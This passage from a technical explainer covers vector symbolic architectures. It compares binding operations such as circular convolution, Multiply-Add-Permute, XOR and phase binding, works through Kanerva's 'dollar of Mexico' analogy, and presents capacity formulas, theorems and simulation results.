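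In the main runs, the network used fixed label vectors rather than inventing its own symbols. When Ganesan and colleagues let training change these vectors on one dataset, while keeping them unitary, accuracy hardly changed. In the largest network they tried, it was 58.18% with learned vectors and 58.51% with fixed ones. Without the projection that kept them unitary, learning the vectors brought performance back down to chance. *Multi-label Learning with Random Circular Vectors* (2024) extended the approach to vectors whose elements are angles, again starting from random ones. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) objects that random vectors have no grounding in perceptual data. It instead trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The aim is for the codes it learns from data to be close to unitary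 and so suitable for binding.

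## Binding by cheaper operations

Circular convolution adds up all n² cells of the tensor product table, and with ordinary random vectors the recovered fillers are somewhat noisy. A faster operation keeps only the n cells on the table's main diagonal, which is the same as multiplying the role and the filler element by element. This takes n steps, while convolution by the fast Fourier transform takes about n log n.

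Element-wise multiplication can't be undone for many vectors, though. The role (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the filler (5, 2, 7) multiply to (4, 1.2, 0), and the 7 can't be recovered because it was multiplied by 0. Several schemes avoid this by limiting the values that a vector may contain.

### Signs and bits

Multiply-Add-Permute, which Gayler introduced in 1998, uses vectors of +1 and −1 and binds them by multiplying corresponding elements. Binding the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) with the role (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (1, −1, 1, −1). The role flips the sign of the second and third elements, so multiplying by it again flips them back and returns the filler exactly. Binding is therefore self-inverse, so a system can unbind with the same operation and vector it used to bind.

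Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes, developed in the 1990s, bind vectors of bits with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

| Vector | Bits |
|---|---|
| Role | 10110010 |
| Filler | 01100110 |
| Role XOR filler | 11010100 |
| The result XOR role | 01100110 |

Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns XOR into multiplication, so the two schemes have the same algebra. XOR is one of the simplest operations a processor performs, and each element needs only one bit of memory.

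Adding ±1 vectors produces whole numbers other than ±1. A system can keep these, or it can take a majority vote at each position and break ties at random. Voting keeps the vector small but discards information. If a binary vector holds three pairs, the majority bit at any position differs from a particular pair's bit only when both other pairs have the opposite bit, which happens a quarter of the time. XOR with that pair's role therefore returns a vector that matches the right filler in about 75% of its bits and an unrelated vector in about 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is about 7,500 matches for the right filler and 5,000 for an unrelated vector, with a standard deviation of about 50 for unrelated vectors. Unbinding a single pair is exact, but with three pairs the system needs a clean-up memory, which will find the filler easily.

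*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* includes a version of Multiply-Add-Permute whose elements can take any value between −1 and 1. Unbinding in this version is approximate. If an element of the role is 0.3, for instance, multiplying by it once to bind and again to unbind shrinks the filler's element to 9% of its original size.

### Phases and positions

In the Fourier form of holographic reduced representations, each element of a vector is an angle, called a phase. Plate's unitary vectors have Fourier coefficients of magnitude 1, so their phases contain all the information. The Fourier form stores these phases directly and never transforms them back. The system binds a role to a filler by adding their angles, and unbinds them by subtracting the role's angles. For example, binding 350° with 30° gives 380°, which is the same angle as 20°, and subtracting 30° returns 350°. Unbinding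 is exact and takes n steps for a vector of n elements. To bundle vectors, the system treats each angle as a point on a circle, adds the corresponding points and, in the version that *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* tests, keeps only the angle of the result.

If a system allows only the angles 0° and 180°, adding an angle to itself always gives 0° or 360°, and adding angles is equivalent to multiplying signs. Whether binding is its own inverse therefore depends more on the vectors than on the operation.

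Other angles allow counting by repeated binding, which XOR cannot do because binding with the same vector twice cancels out. *A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (Krausse, Neftci and colleagues, 2025) represents the position (3, 7) by binding three copies of a vector X with seven copies of a vector Y. Binding two more copies of X and one more of Y gives (5, 8), and multiplying the angles of X by 0.5 gives half a step. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Chung, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict moves on a grid of 100 squares in this way, with learned angles for each square and each move.

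Sparse vectors, in which most elements are 0, can be bound by adding positions, much as phases are bound by adding angles. One scheme divides the vector into equal segments with one active unit in each. With three segments of four units, numbered 0 to 3, a role with active units at (1, 3, 0) and a filler with active units at (2, 2, 3) bind to (3, 1, 3). The positions are added segment by segment and wrap around after 3. Subtracting the role's positions recovers the filler. This is equivalent to using phases restricted to multiples of a quarter turn. The number of operations grows in proportion to n, but a program that stores only the positions needs one addition per segment.

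Bundling such vectors is a problem because, as Krausse and colleagues note, the sum has several active units in a segment and so is less sparse than the vectors themselves. Shifting by half a position is also a problem, because a single active unit can only move by whole positions.

### Multiplication and division

Training adjusts a network's numbers by small amounts, which suits real values better than bits or positions. In *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024) designed Hadamard-derived linear binding for this setting. They started from circular convolution and replaced the Fourier transform with the Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions. When they also applied the transform to the input vectors, all the transforms cancelled out. This left element-wise multiplication for binding and element-wise division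 for unbinding, each taking n steps.

Dividing by the role recovers the filler of a single pair exactly. If the vector holds other pairs, the division also scales their contributions, so role elements near zero magnify the crosstalk. Weak frequencies have the same effect when the exact inverse is used with circular convolution.

Alam and colleagues keep the elements away from zero by drawing each one from one of two narrow normal distributions, centred on μ and −μ, with variance 1/n. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) sets μ to 0.5. At n = 512, zero is then about 11 standard deviations from either centre, so the vectors are close to strings of +0.5 and −0.5. The scheme is in effect a looser version of Multiply-Add-Permute that leaves some room for training to adjust the values. A trained network will not produce such vectors by default,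 so Dhrubo and colleagues train an autoencoder with penalties for departing from the required mean, average magnitude and length.

When a vector holds k pairs, the recovered filler has a cosine of about 1/√k with the original. Alam and colleagues multiply this score by √k, which brings it to about 1 for a filler that is present and leaves it near 0 on average for one that is absent. This makes it easier to use the same threshold for vectors with different numbers of pairs. Because the noise is also multiplied by √k and the ranking of the scores stays the same, the right filler is no easier to tell from the wrong ones.

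### The dollar of Mexico

*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* classifies binding operations by whether the result is dissimilar to its inputs, whether binding is self-inverse, and whether the inverse is exact. Nearly all the schemes it covers produce dissimilar results. The exception is context-dependent thinning, which overlays two sparse vectors and then switches off some of the active units, leaving a result that still resembles both inputs. It has no unbinding operation, so the system has to search its stored vectors for the closest matches, one level of structure at a time.

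Self-inverse binding allows a neat form of reasoning by analogy. Kanerva (2010), in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"*, represents a country as a record of roles and fillers:

U = (name ∘ usa) + (capital ∘ washington) + (currency ∘ dollar)

M = (name ∘ mexico) + (capital ∘ mexico city) + (currency ∘ peso)

To answer the question in the title, the system first binds the two records together. Binding distributes over addition, so the result F = U ∘ M has nine terms, one for each way of combining a pair from U with a pair from M. In three of these terms the roles match and cancel. For example,

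(currency ∘ dollar) ∘ (currency ∘ peso) = (currency ∘ currency) ∘ (dollar ∘ peso) = dollar ∘ peso

because binding any vector with itself gives a vector of ones, which leaves other vectors unchanged. The other two matching terms become usa ∘ mexico and washington ∘ mexico city. In the remaining six terms, such as name ∘ usa ∘ capital ∘ mexico city, nothing cancels, and these terms resemble no known vector.

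The system then binds F with "dollar". The term dollar ∘ peso becomes dollar ∘ dollar ∘ peso, which is peso. The other eight terms are noise. If the system uses plain sums instead of majority voting, the result is a sum of nine nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length, so its cosine with "peso" is about 1/√9, or 0.33. At n = 10,000, the cosine with an unrelated vector has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

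The query contains no term for currency, and the same F can be used for other queries. Binding F with "washington" gives Mexico City, and binding it with "peso" gives the dollar. Once the system has F, it can discard both records.

The same procedure fails with phases, because binding the records adds the angles for "currency" twice instead of cancelling them. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* notes that Kanerva's method works only with self-inverse binding and that other schemes need two steps. The first step unbinds "dollar" from U, which gives a noisy version of "currency". The second unbinds that result from M, which gives a noisy version of "peso". Both records must therefore be stored.

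A single mapping vector is still possible without self-inverse binding. Krausse and colleagues make one by unbinding one record from the other. In the currency example, this subtracts the angles of (currency ∘ dollar) from those of (currency ∘ peso). The angles for "currency" cancel, leaving the difference between "peso" and "dollar", and adding "dollar" gives "peso". Krausse and colleagues use the method to match people in two family trees, where a query for Charles's counterpart in the other family returns Harry. *Sparse binding demo* reworks Kanerva's example with sparse vectors of 2,000 units in 100 segments, also with a separate inverse. Such a mapping vector has a direction, so the system must bind to get from the dollar to the peso and unbind to get back. Self-inverse binding removes the need to track the direction, but reasoning by analogy does not depend on it.

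### When a role meets itself

The cancellation that makes the dollar example work also damages nested structures. Plate's stack stores its items as x₁ + p ∘ x₂ + p ∘ p ∘ x₃ + p ∘ p ∘ p ∘ x₄. If binding is self-inverse, each p ∘ p disappears, and the stack becomes x₁ + p ∘ x₂ + x₃ + p ∘ x₄. Items one and three now share a position, as do items two and four, so the stack no longer records whether item one or item three is on top.

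Sentences have the same problem. Ignoring the verbs, "Bob knows that Mary thinks that Paul likes John" has the vector

agent ∘ bob + object ∘ (agent ∘ mary + object ∘ (agent ∘ paul + object ∘ john))

Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling each pair of "object" roles gives

agent ∘ bob + object ∘ agent ∘ mary + agent ∘ paul + object ∘ john

A query for the agent of the whole sentence returns Bob and Paul equally strongly. More clean-up or longer vectors would not help, because the vector encodes both in exactly the same way.

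Cancellation can also erase fillers. If a system binds animals together to record which ones are standing together, it can't distinguish two cats from two dogs, because cat ∘ cat and dog ∘ dog both equal the vector of ones. Binding by adding phases avoids this, since adding an angle to itself usually gives a new angle. Circular convolution with random vectors also avoids it.

### The agent of the object

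In all the fixed-length schemes so far, the order of binding makes no difference to the result, which mathematicians describe by saying that binding is commutative. That is convenient for moves on a grid, where going right and then up leads to the same place as going up and then right. It is a problem for paths through a structure. Consider two sentences:

- Mary's defeat of John caused Paul's defeat of Luke.
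- Mary's defeat of Paul caused John's defeat of Luke.

In each sentence, the agent of "caused" is one defeat and the object is another. In the first sentence, John is the object of the defeat that is the agent, which contributes agent ∘ object ∘ john. In the second, he is the agent of the defeat that is the object, which contributes object ∘ agent ∘ john. With commutative binding, these are the same vector. Paul trades places with John, so his two terms are also the same. Mary and Luke have the same roles in both sentences, so the two sentences have identical vectors, although John loses in one and wins in the other. Commutative binding therefore fails the first requirement for a solution to the binding problem, that different pairings must give different vectors.

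Plate's verb-specific roles are one remedy. If "cause" and "defeat" each have their own agent and object vectors, John's term in the first sentence combines the agent of "cause" with the object of "defeat". In the second, it combines the object of "cause" with the agent of "defeat". These products differ, so the two sentences have different representations. This scheme requires more role vectors, and what a system learns about the agents of one verb no longer applies automatically to the agents of another. A designer can restore some of that generalization by giving all agent roles a shared component. But verb-specific roles do not help when a clause contains another clause with the same verb, as in "Bob knows that Mary knows that Paul left".

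Permutation is a more general remedy. A permutation rearranges the elements of a vector in a fixed way, for instance by moving each one place to the right and the last one to the front. This shift turns the role 10110010 into 01011001. The XOR of the two is 11101011, whereas the XOR of the role with itself is all zeros. A system can therefore use plain roles at the top level, permuted roles one level down, and twice-permuted roles below that. Repeated roles then no longer cancel, and "agent of the object" has a different vector from "object of the agent". Krausse and colleagues use permutation in their family trees because "left, then right" would otherwise have the same vector as "right, then left". *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* uses it to encode spelling, representing "the" by binding "t" with a once-permuted "h" and a twice-permuted "e", so other orders of the same letters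 give other vectors.

The choice of permutation matters for circular convolution. Gosmann and Eliasmith (2019) point out in *Vector-Derived Transformation Binding* that moving every element one place to the right is the same as binding with the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, …). The shift therefore commutes with other convolutions. Binding "agent" with a shifted "object" gives the same vector as binding "object" with a shifted "agent", so John and Paul remain interchangeable. A random reordering of the elements does not have this problem.

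Permutation also requires the system to keep track of how deeply each clause is nested. The clause "Mary defeated John" has one vector when it stands alone and another when it is part of a longer sentence, so the system must undo the permutation before it can look the clause up in its clean-up memory. Permutation does almost no arithmetic but moves every element through memory, as Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration…*. Moving data often takes more time and energy than computing with it, and a specialised chip may need extra wiring to rearrange the elements.

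### Matrices as roles

The order in which matrices are multiplied usually affects the result, so a scheme that represents roles as matrices can distinguish the agent of an object from the object of an agent without permutation.

Matrix binding of additive terms gives each role an n × n matrix and binds a filler to the role by multiplying the filler by that matrix. The matrix is orthonormal, so it preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose is its exact inverse. Binding takes n² steps. At n = 512, each role's matrix has 262,144 entries, as many as the tensor product of a single role-filler pair, but the bound vector has only 512. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* saves memory by generating one random matrix and shifting its rows and columns by a different amount for each role. Roles are matrices and fillers are vectors. A system can find John by applying the inverse of the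 "agent" matrix, but it has to try the roles one by one to find out which one John occupies.

Gosmann and Eliasmith instead make the matrix out of an ordinary vector, in a method they call vector-derived transformation binding. The length n has to be a square number. The system arranges the role's n elements in a square, multiplies them by the fourth root of n, and applies the resulting matrix to each successive block of √n elements in the filler. For n = 4, the role (0.42, 0.57, −0.57, 0.42) becomes, after rounding, a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The filler (5, 2, 7, 1) has two blocks:

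- (5, 2) becomes (0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, −0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) = (4.6, −2.8)
- (7, 1) becomes (0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1, −0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 1) = (5, −5)

The bound vector is (4.6, −2.8, 5, −5). To unbind, the system multiplies it by the transpose of the matrix, which returns (5, 2, 7, 1). The recovery is exact because the matrix in this example is a rotation. A random role gives a matrix that is only roughly orthonormal, so in general the recovery is approximate.

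This method applies a matrix of n entries to each of √n blocks, which takes n√n multiplications. At n = 1,024, that is about 33,000, compared with about a million for a full matrix and 1,024 for element-wise binding. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* lists the complexity of all matrix binding as n², which is too high for this method.

Vector-derived transformation binding also requires a system to remove nested roles one at a time, starting with the outermost, because the result depends on how the bindings are grouped as well as on their order. With circular convolution, a system can combine "object of cause" and "agent" into one vector and remove both roles at once. Vector-derived transformation binding still lets a system look up a role from its filler, because a fixed rearrangement of the bound vector's elements swaps the two.

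*Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (Yeung, Zou and colleagues, 2024) replaces each phase with a small m × m unitary matrix, the complex-number counterpart of an orthonormal one. Binding multiplies the matrices at corresponding positions, and unbinding uses their exact inverses. When m is 1, this is phase binding. As m grows, binding retains more of the tensor product. Phase binding keeps only the cells on the diagonal of the table, while this scheme keeps blocks of cells along the diagonal and mixes the cells within each block. At the extreme, a single block covers the whole table. Yeung and colleagues therefore place their method between phase binding and the full tensor product.

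Each matrix holds m² numbers in place of one, and multiplying two matrices takes m³ multiplications. With 1,000 positions and m = 3, a vector has 9,000 complex numbers and binding takes 27,000 multiplications, compared with 1,000 of each for phases. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues timed a small sequence-classification task on a graphics processor. Inference with the matrices took 38 times as long as with phases at 1,000 positions and 12 times as long at 8,000. They then wrote out each matrix's entries in a single list before comparing vectors, which gives the same similarity score and brought inference times within 5% of those for phases. This shortcut applies only to comparing vectors. Binding still needs the matrix multiplications, and the lists still hold m² numbers for every position.

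The following table compares the schemes. "Exact" means that unbinding returns the filler without error when the vector holds only one pair. In every scheme, more pairs add crosstalk. The table shows how the number of steps grows with the amount of data in a vector. Running time also depends on the kind of step, which ranges from an XOR of two bits to a multiplication of complex numbers.

| Scheme | Inverse | Self-inverse | Commutative | Cost of binding |
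|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-Add-Permute (±1) | exact | yes | yes | n |
| Binary Spatter Codes | exact | yes | yes | n |
| Fourier form of HRR (phases) | exact | no | yes | n |
| Shifts within sparse segments | exact | no | yes | n |
| Hadamard-derived linear binding | exact | no | yes | n |
| HRR (circular convolution) | approximate for random roles | no | yes | n log n |
| Vector-derived transformation binding | approximate for random roles | no | no | n√n |
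| Matrix binding of additive terms | exact | no | no | n² |
| Generalised HRR, n numbers in m × m blocks | exact | no | no, if m > 1 | n × m |

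## What the mathematics says about noise and capacity

An exact inverse removes the noise from a single pair but not the crosstalk between several. No fixed-length binding that distributes over addition can avoid that crosstalk for arbitrary fillers. Two fillers of length n contain 2n numbers, but the vector that stores them has only n, so many different pairs of fillers must produce the same vector. In circular convolution, for example, the unitary role (1, 0, 0) leaves a filler unchanged, and the unitary role (0, 1, 0) rotates its elements one place to the right. Binding (5, 2, 7) to the first role and a vector of zeros to the second gives the sum (5, 2, 7). Binding zeros to the first and (2, 7, 5) to the second gives the same sum. Recovering the right fillers therefore requires prior information about which vectors are possible. Capacity is the number of pairs a vector can hold before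 noise makes a wrong item in the clean-up memory the closest match.

### The score of the right answer

Suppose a vector t holds k pairs, c₁ ⊛ x₁ + … + cₖ ⊛ xₖ, and every role and filler has independent random elements with mean zero and variance 1/n. To find the filler of c₁, the system binds t with the approximate inverse c₁* and takes the dot product of the result with each known vector y. The score of y is

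y · (c₁* ⊛ t) = (c₁ ⊛ y) · t = Σᵢ (c₁ ⊛ y) · (cᵢ ⊛ xᵢ)

so unbinding and then comparing is equivalent to building the candidate pair c₁ ⊛ y and comparing it with everything in the sum.

If y is the right filler, the term for i = 1 is the signal, and it equals the squared magnitude of c₁ ⊛ x₁, which is about 1. Each of the other k − 1 terms is the dot product of two unrelated vectors of magnitude about 1, so it has mean zero and variance 1/n. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to (k − 1)/n, and their sum, the crosstalk, has a standard deviation of about √(k/n).

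The pair the system is reading also adds some noise, because an ordinary random role is not exactly unitary. With this noise included, Hiratani and Sompolinsky calculate score variances of (k + 3)/n for the right filler, (k + 2)/n for a filler from another stored pair, and (k + 1)/n for an item that is not in the sum. For n = 512 and k = 3, the right filler has a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.108, and an item that is not in the sum has a mean score of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.088.

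These figures give the chance that a clean-up memory of 1,024 items picks the wrong one. The right filler's lead over a given wrong item has mean 1 and standard deviation √(6/512 + 4/512), or 0.14. The memory picks that wrong item only if the lead falls more than seven standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 4 in 10¹³. With 1,023 wrong items, the total is about 4 in ten billion. The exact figure is unreliable because the scores are only approximately normal and the approximation is poor so far from the mean, but errors should still be extremely rare. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.1% for ten pairs and 6% for twenty, so performance declines slowly at first and then quickly.

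### Pairs are expensive and vocabulary is cheap

Plate set a harder task, in which the system does not know which vectors were bound. It has to test every combination of two known vectors, more than half a million of them for a vocabulary of 1,024, and decide whether each is in the sum. He let q be the chance of making even one error and solved the resulting equation numerically for 2 to 14 pairs and vocabularies of a hundred to ten billion items. A simple rule fits the solutions well:

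n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

where m is the number of known items. For m = 1,024 and q = 0.05, it asks for about 260 elements to store three pairs and about 750 to store ten. With 512 elements and three pairs, q is about 0.1%. That is much higher than the error rate for a single query because the system has so many more opportunities to go wrong.

The rule is a fit to numerical results. Plate also derived a lower bound on capacity analytically, k > n / (16 ln(m²/q)) − 2. This bound is very conservative, requiring about 1,350 elements where the fitted rule requires 260. For 512 elements, again with m = 1,024 and q = 0.05, the bound is slightly below zero, so it does not guarantee room for even one pair.

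Both formulas make n grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, found the same pattern across many schemes. They studied networks that store a sequence by applying a fixed orthogonal matrix to their activity at each step and then adding the vector for the next item. Depending on the matrix, this is equivalent to binding by permutation, circular convolution, phases or random matrices. For long sequences, accuracy in all of them depends on the vocabulary size and on a single quantity,

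s = √(n/k)

which is the right item's lead measured in standard deviations of the noise. The distribution from which a designer draws the elements makes no difference. Zeroing out most of the elements at random makes no difference either, until some vectors contain nothing but zeros.

When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is approximately ½(m − 1)e^(−s²/4). Setting this equal to a tolerable error rate ε and solving for the vector length gives

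n = 4k [ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)]

Each new vocabulary item adds one more competitor, and a slightly longer vector makes every competitor exponentially less likely to win. Each new pair, by contrast, adds noise to every comparison. For an error rate of 1% per query, the formula gives these approximate lengths:

| Known items | 3 pairs | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 430 | 4,300 |
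| 1,000,000 | 210 | 710 | 7,100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300 | 990 | 9,900 |

Going from a thousand items to a billion slightly more than doubles the vector length needed, whereas going from ten pairs to a hundred multiplies it by ten. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a similar law for features that share the units of a network layer. If k features are active at once in d units, the largest usable set of features grows exponentially with d/k.

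If noise flips a tenth of the elements of a ±1 vector before readout, s² falls to about 64% of its original value, as if the vector were 36% shorter. Empty positions in a sequence add no crosstalk, so the crosstalk in a sparse sequence depends only on the number of items it contains. For a fixed s, the total information in the memory grows in proportion to n. Frady and colleagues find that this total peaks when the memory is full enough for some answers to be wrong. A system that needs reliable answers must therefore store fewer items than the number that maximizes total information.

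### What nesting adds

Plate measures the size of a nested structure by the number of terms left after multiplying out the brackets. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has five: the label "cause", hunger as its agent, and then "eat", Mark and the fish, each bound to the object role of "cause". The required vector length grows almost linearly with the number of terms.

How quickly the terms accumulate depends on the shape of the structure. Suppose every clause has a label and two roles. If only one role in each clause holds another clause, each level adds two terms, giving 3, 5, 7 and so on. If both roles hold clauses, the number of terms roughly doubles with each level, giving 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Encoding a full tree in a fixed-length vector therefore still involves exponential growth, but the growth adds noise instead of units.

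Rescaling makes deeply nested items even harder to read, because Plate's division by √3 at every level weakens an item while the noise stays about the same. Reading the innermost item directly with the same reliability requires three times as many vector dimensions for each extra level. Unbinding several ordinary random roles adds further noise, which this factor of three does not include.

Majority voting has a similar effect on binary vectors. The 75% agreement after a vote among three vectors drops to 62.5% if the result is one of three inputs to another vote, and to about 56% after a third. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove that adding vectors one at a time, with a vote after each, is especially harmful. After r vectors, the result agrees with the first vector in a fraction ½ + 1/2ʳ of positions. For nine vectors that is 50.2%,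 which is indistinguishable from chance in a 10,000-bit vector. Agreement is about 64% if a single vote combines all nine.

### Theorems about random vectors

The error estimates so far rely on normal distributions. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by treating a vocabulary of random ±1 vectors as a tool for compression. A very long list of zeros and ones, with a position for each possible item, can describe a set of items. Bundling the items' vectors compresses that list to n numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, guarantees that this compression nearly preserves magnitudes and dot products, which give the sizes of sets and their overlaps.

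Bound pairs complicate the proof because they are not independent, even when the original vectors are. With self-inverse binding, for example, (red ∘ square) ∘ (square ∘ blue) = red ∘ blue, so any two of these pairs determine the third. Clarkson and colleagues prove that a length of order ε⁻² log³(k/εδ) keeps the squared magnitude of a sum of k pairs accurate to within a fraction ε, except with probability δ. Detecting one pair among k requires an ε of about 1/√k, so the guaranteed length is proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it does not replace Plate's rule for choosing a length.

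For products of j vectors instead of two, the power of the logarithm rises to j + 1 and the constant grows quickly with j. This length is sufficient, but a shorter one may also work. When the system keeps only the majority sign, Clarkson and colleagues prove that a length of order k log(m/δ) is enough to test for a role-filler pair. They assume that roles and fillers come from separate sets and that no role occurs in two pairs.

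An earlier analysis by Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2021) starts from incoherence, which measures how large the dot products between different items' vectors can be. Vectors need not be random to meet a limit on incoherence, but a worst-case guarantee is much weaker than an average-case one. Suppose no two bound pairs have a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value. With k stored pairs, a pair that is present scores at least 1 − 0.05(k − 1) and one that is absent scores at most 0.05k, so the scores are guaranteed not to overlap only up to ten pairs. For random vectors with 10,000 elements, a typical cosine is 0.01 and the interference mostly cancels. By the formula of Frady and colleagues, one such vector could hold about 230 pairs with a vocabulary of 1,000 and a 1% error rate.

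A designer can also choose structured vectors. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) takes them from an error-correcting code and gives an algorithm that recovers all the items in a sum. Recovery is guaranteed if the noise added to each block of N elements has a magnitude below √N/2. This is possible because the algorithm uses the structure of the code, whereas a simple dot product with each candidate would still contain crosstalk.

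### Limits on every binding operation

Hiratani and Sompolinsky tested whether a better binding operation would reduce the crosstalk. They considered all operations in which each element of the bound vector is a weighted sum of products of one role element and one filler element, including circular convolution, element-wise multiplication and the tensor product. They assumed that the elements are independent and normally distributed, and that the unbinding step has the same form and returns the filler at its original strength on average.

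They prove that, for large k and under a mild technical condition, the mean squared error of the recovered filler is at least kn/N_c plus a term that does not depend on k. N_c is the number of elements in the bound vector, and error is measured in units of the variance of a filler element. When N_c = n, the error grows at least as fast as k. Circular convolution has an error of k + 2/n, so it is nearly optimal for large k. The tensor product has n² elements, which lowers the first term of the bound to k/n. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) propose a memory of dᵖ numbers. Its noise is √((k − 1)/dᵖ), which follows the same pattern with the total size of the memory in place of n.

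Some improvement on circular convolution is possible when k, the number of pairs, is small. Hiratani and Sompolinsky ran a computer search for the best operation, and it converged on one that divides the vectors into blocks of eight and multiplies the blocks as octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. According to their formulas, for three pairs and a known vocabulary, this helps about as much as lengthening a circular-convolution vector by 29%. For twenty pairs, the equivalent lengthening is about 5%.

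The Welch bound sets a limit that does not depend on the binding operation at all. A system has no interference only if the vectors it must tell apart are all at right angles, and n dimensions have room for at most n such vectors. For a larger number N of vectors of magnitude 1, the average squared cosine between them is at least

(N − n) / (n(N − 1))

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *TANSAR*. All the dot products form an N × N table with ones on the diagonal, so the table's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, add up to N. At most n of them are non-zero, because the vectors have n dimensions. The squares of n numbers that add up to N total at least N²/n, so the squared eigenvalues total at least that much. The squared entries in the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting N for the diagonal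 and dividing by the N(N − 1) other entries gives the bound.

Twenty roles and 1,024 fillers can form 20,480 different pairs. In 512 dimensions, the Welch bound requires the cosines between the pairs' vectors to have a root-mean-square value of at least 0.0436. Random vectors have 0.0442, so their average interference is already almost as low as possible. Some interference among the pairs is unavoidable, but a clean-up memory can still find the right answer, which only has to score higher than the others.

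### When vectors are not independent

The error probabilities above are calculated over random choices of the vocabulary vectors. Plate emphasises that once the vectors are fixed, a given query on a given structure either always works or always fails. If the vectors are learned in training instead of drawn at random, the probabilities no longer apply, and the similarities between vectors have to be measured or controlled.

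Similar roles cause a more serious problem than noise. Unbinding with one role also returns part of the other role's filler, as with overlapping roles in a tensor product. Longer vectors reduce the noise but not this unwanted filler.

When a wrong filler has a cosine of ρ with the right one, the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ. Some of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels, so the number of dimensions needed to tell them apart grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ). Plate's vectors for people have two thirds of their content in common, which triples the required number. A cosine of 0.95 would multiply it by 20. This estimate assumes that the noise is spread evenly over all directions. Learned vectors often concentrate in a few directions, which can make the noise worse in the directions where the items differ.

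Abdulla and colleagues calculated how correlated keys affect the capacity of a memory that adds up full tensor products. They compared independent keys of 1,024 elements with artificial keys that each combined a component common to all keys with one of 64 topic components. With average squared crosstalk limited to 0.25 for stored values of magnitude 1, the memory could hold 257 associations with independent keys but only 58 with correlated ones. Subtracting the average key from each correlated key raised the capacity from 58 to 101.

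Identifying the stored values was much easier than reproducing them accurately. In a test with 4,096 associations and correlated keys, the nearest match was still correct 99.5% of the time. But the memory in that test had about a million cells, and the values were independent random vectors. A vector-symbolic architecture with 1,024-element vectors has to store its pairs in 1,024 numbers, and its roles and fillers are not random if training has shaped both.

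## Simulations of storage, retrieval and factoring

Simulations can check the capacity formulas, which rest on approximations. Most of these simulations involve no learning. A program draws a random vector for each item, binds and adds some of them, queries the result, and counts how often the closest match in the clean-up memory is correct.

### Fifteen pairs in one vector

In *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel tested each scheme with a vocabulary of 1,000 random vectors. They stored between 2 and 50 random pairs in one vector, then tried to recover each member of every pair by unbinding with the other. The table gives the vector length at which each scheme recovered 99% of the items from 15 pairs, and the length it needed to identify 15 vectors in a plain sum. The study covers eleven schemes, but the table omits context-dependent thinning because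 it has no unbinding operation.

| Scheme | 15 vectors | 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier form of HRR (phases) | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse vectors, shifts within segments | 320 | 410 |
| Multiply-Add-Permute, whole-number sums | 470 | 490 |
| HRR (circular convolution) | 510 | 520 |
| Vector-derived transformation binding | 510 | 550 |
| Matrix binding of additive terms | 510 | 570 |
| Sparse vectors, shift of the whole vector | 320 | 570 |
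| Multiply-Add-Permute, values from −1 to 1 | 640 | 620 |
| Binary Spatter Codes (XOR) | 750 | 750 |
| Multiply-Add-Permute, majority vote | 790 | 780 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the study ran each setting only ten times and used only square numbers as vector lengths, such as 484 and 529. For most schemes, storing 15 pairs requires vectors of about the same length as storing 15 single vectors, so nearly all the noise comes from adding vectors. The formula n = 4k [ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)] gives a length of about 650 for this task. The schemes that keep full sums needed somewhat less.

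Most of the larger differences come from how a scheme stores the sum. Multiply-Add-Permute needs 490 elements if it keeps whole numbers and 780 if it takes a majority vote, which keeps only the sign. For a normally distributed sum, keeping only the sign has the same effect on the noise as shortening the vector to 2/π (about 64%) of its length, so the majority vote should need about 490/0.64 ≈ 770 elements. Phases do better than signs because each unrelated phase adds half as much noise. The cosine of a random angle has a mean square of ½, while the product of two random signs always has a square of 1.

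The two sparse schemes need vectors of the same length for plain sums but different lengths for role-filler pairs. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel suggest that binding makes the vectors denser. Another likely cause is that two roles sometimes get the same shift, so the system cannot tell their fillers apart. When the whole vector is shifted, only the size of the shift identifies the role, and a vector with 570 elements has only 570 different shifts. Among 15 random roles, the chance that at least two share a shift is about 17%. This would also explain why some retrievals with whole-vector shifts failed even when the vectors were long.

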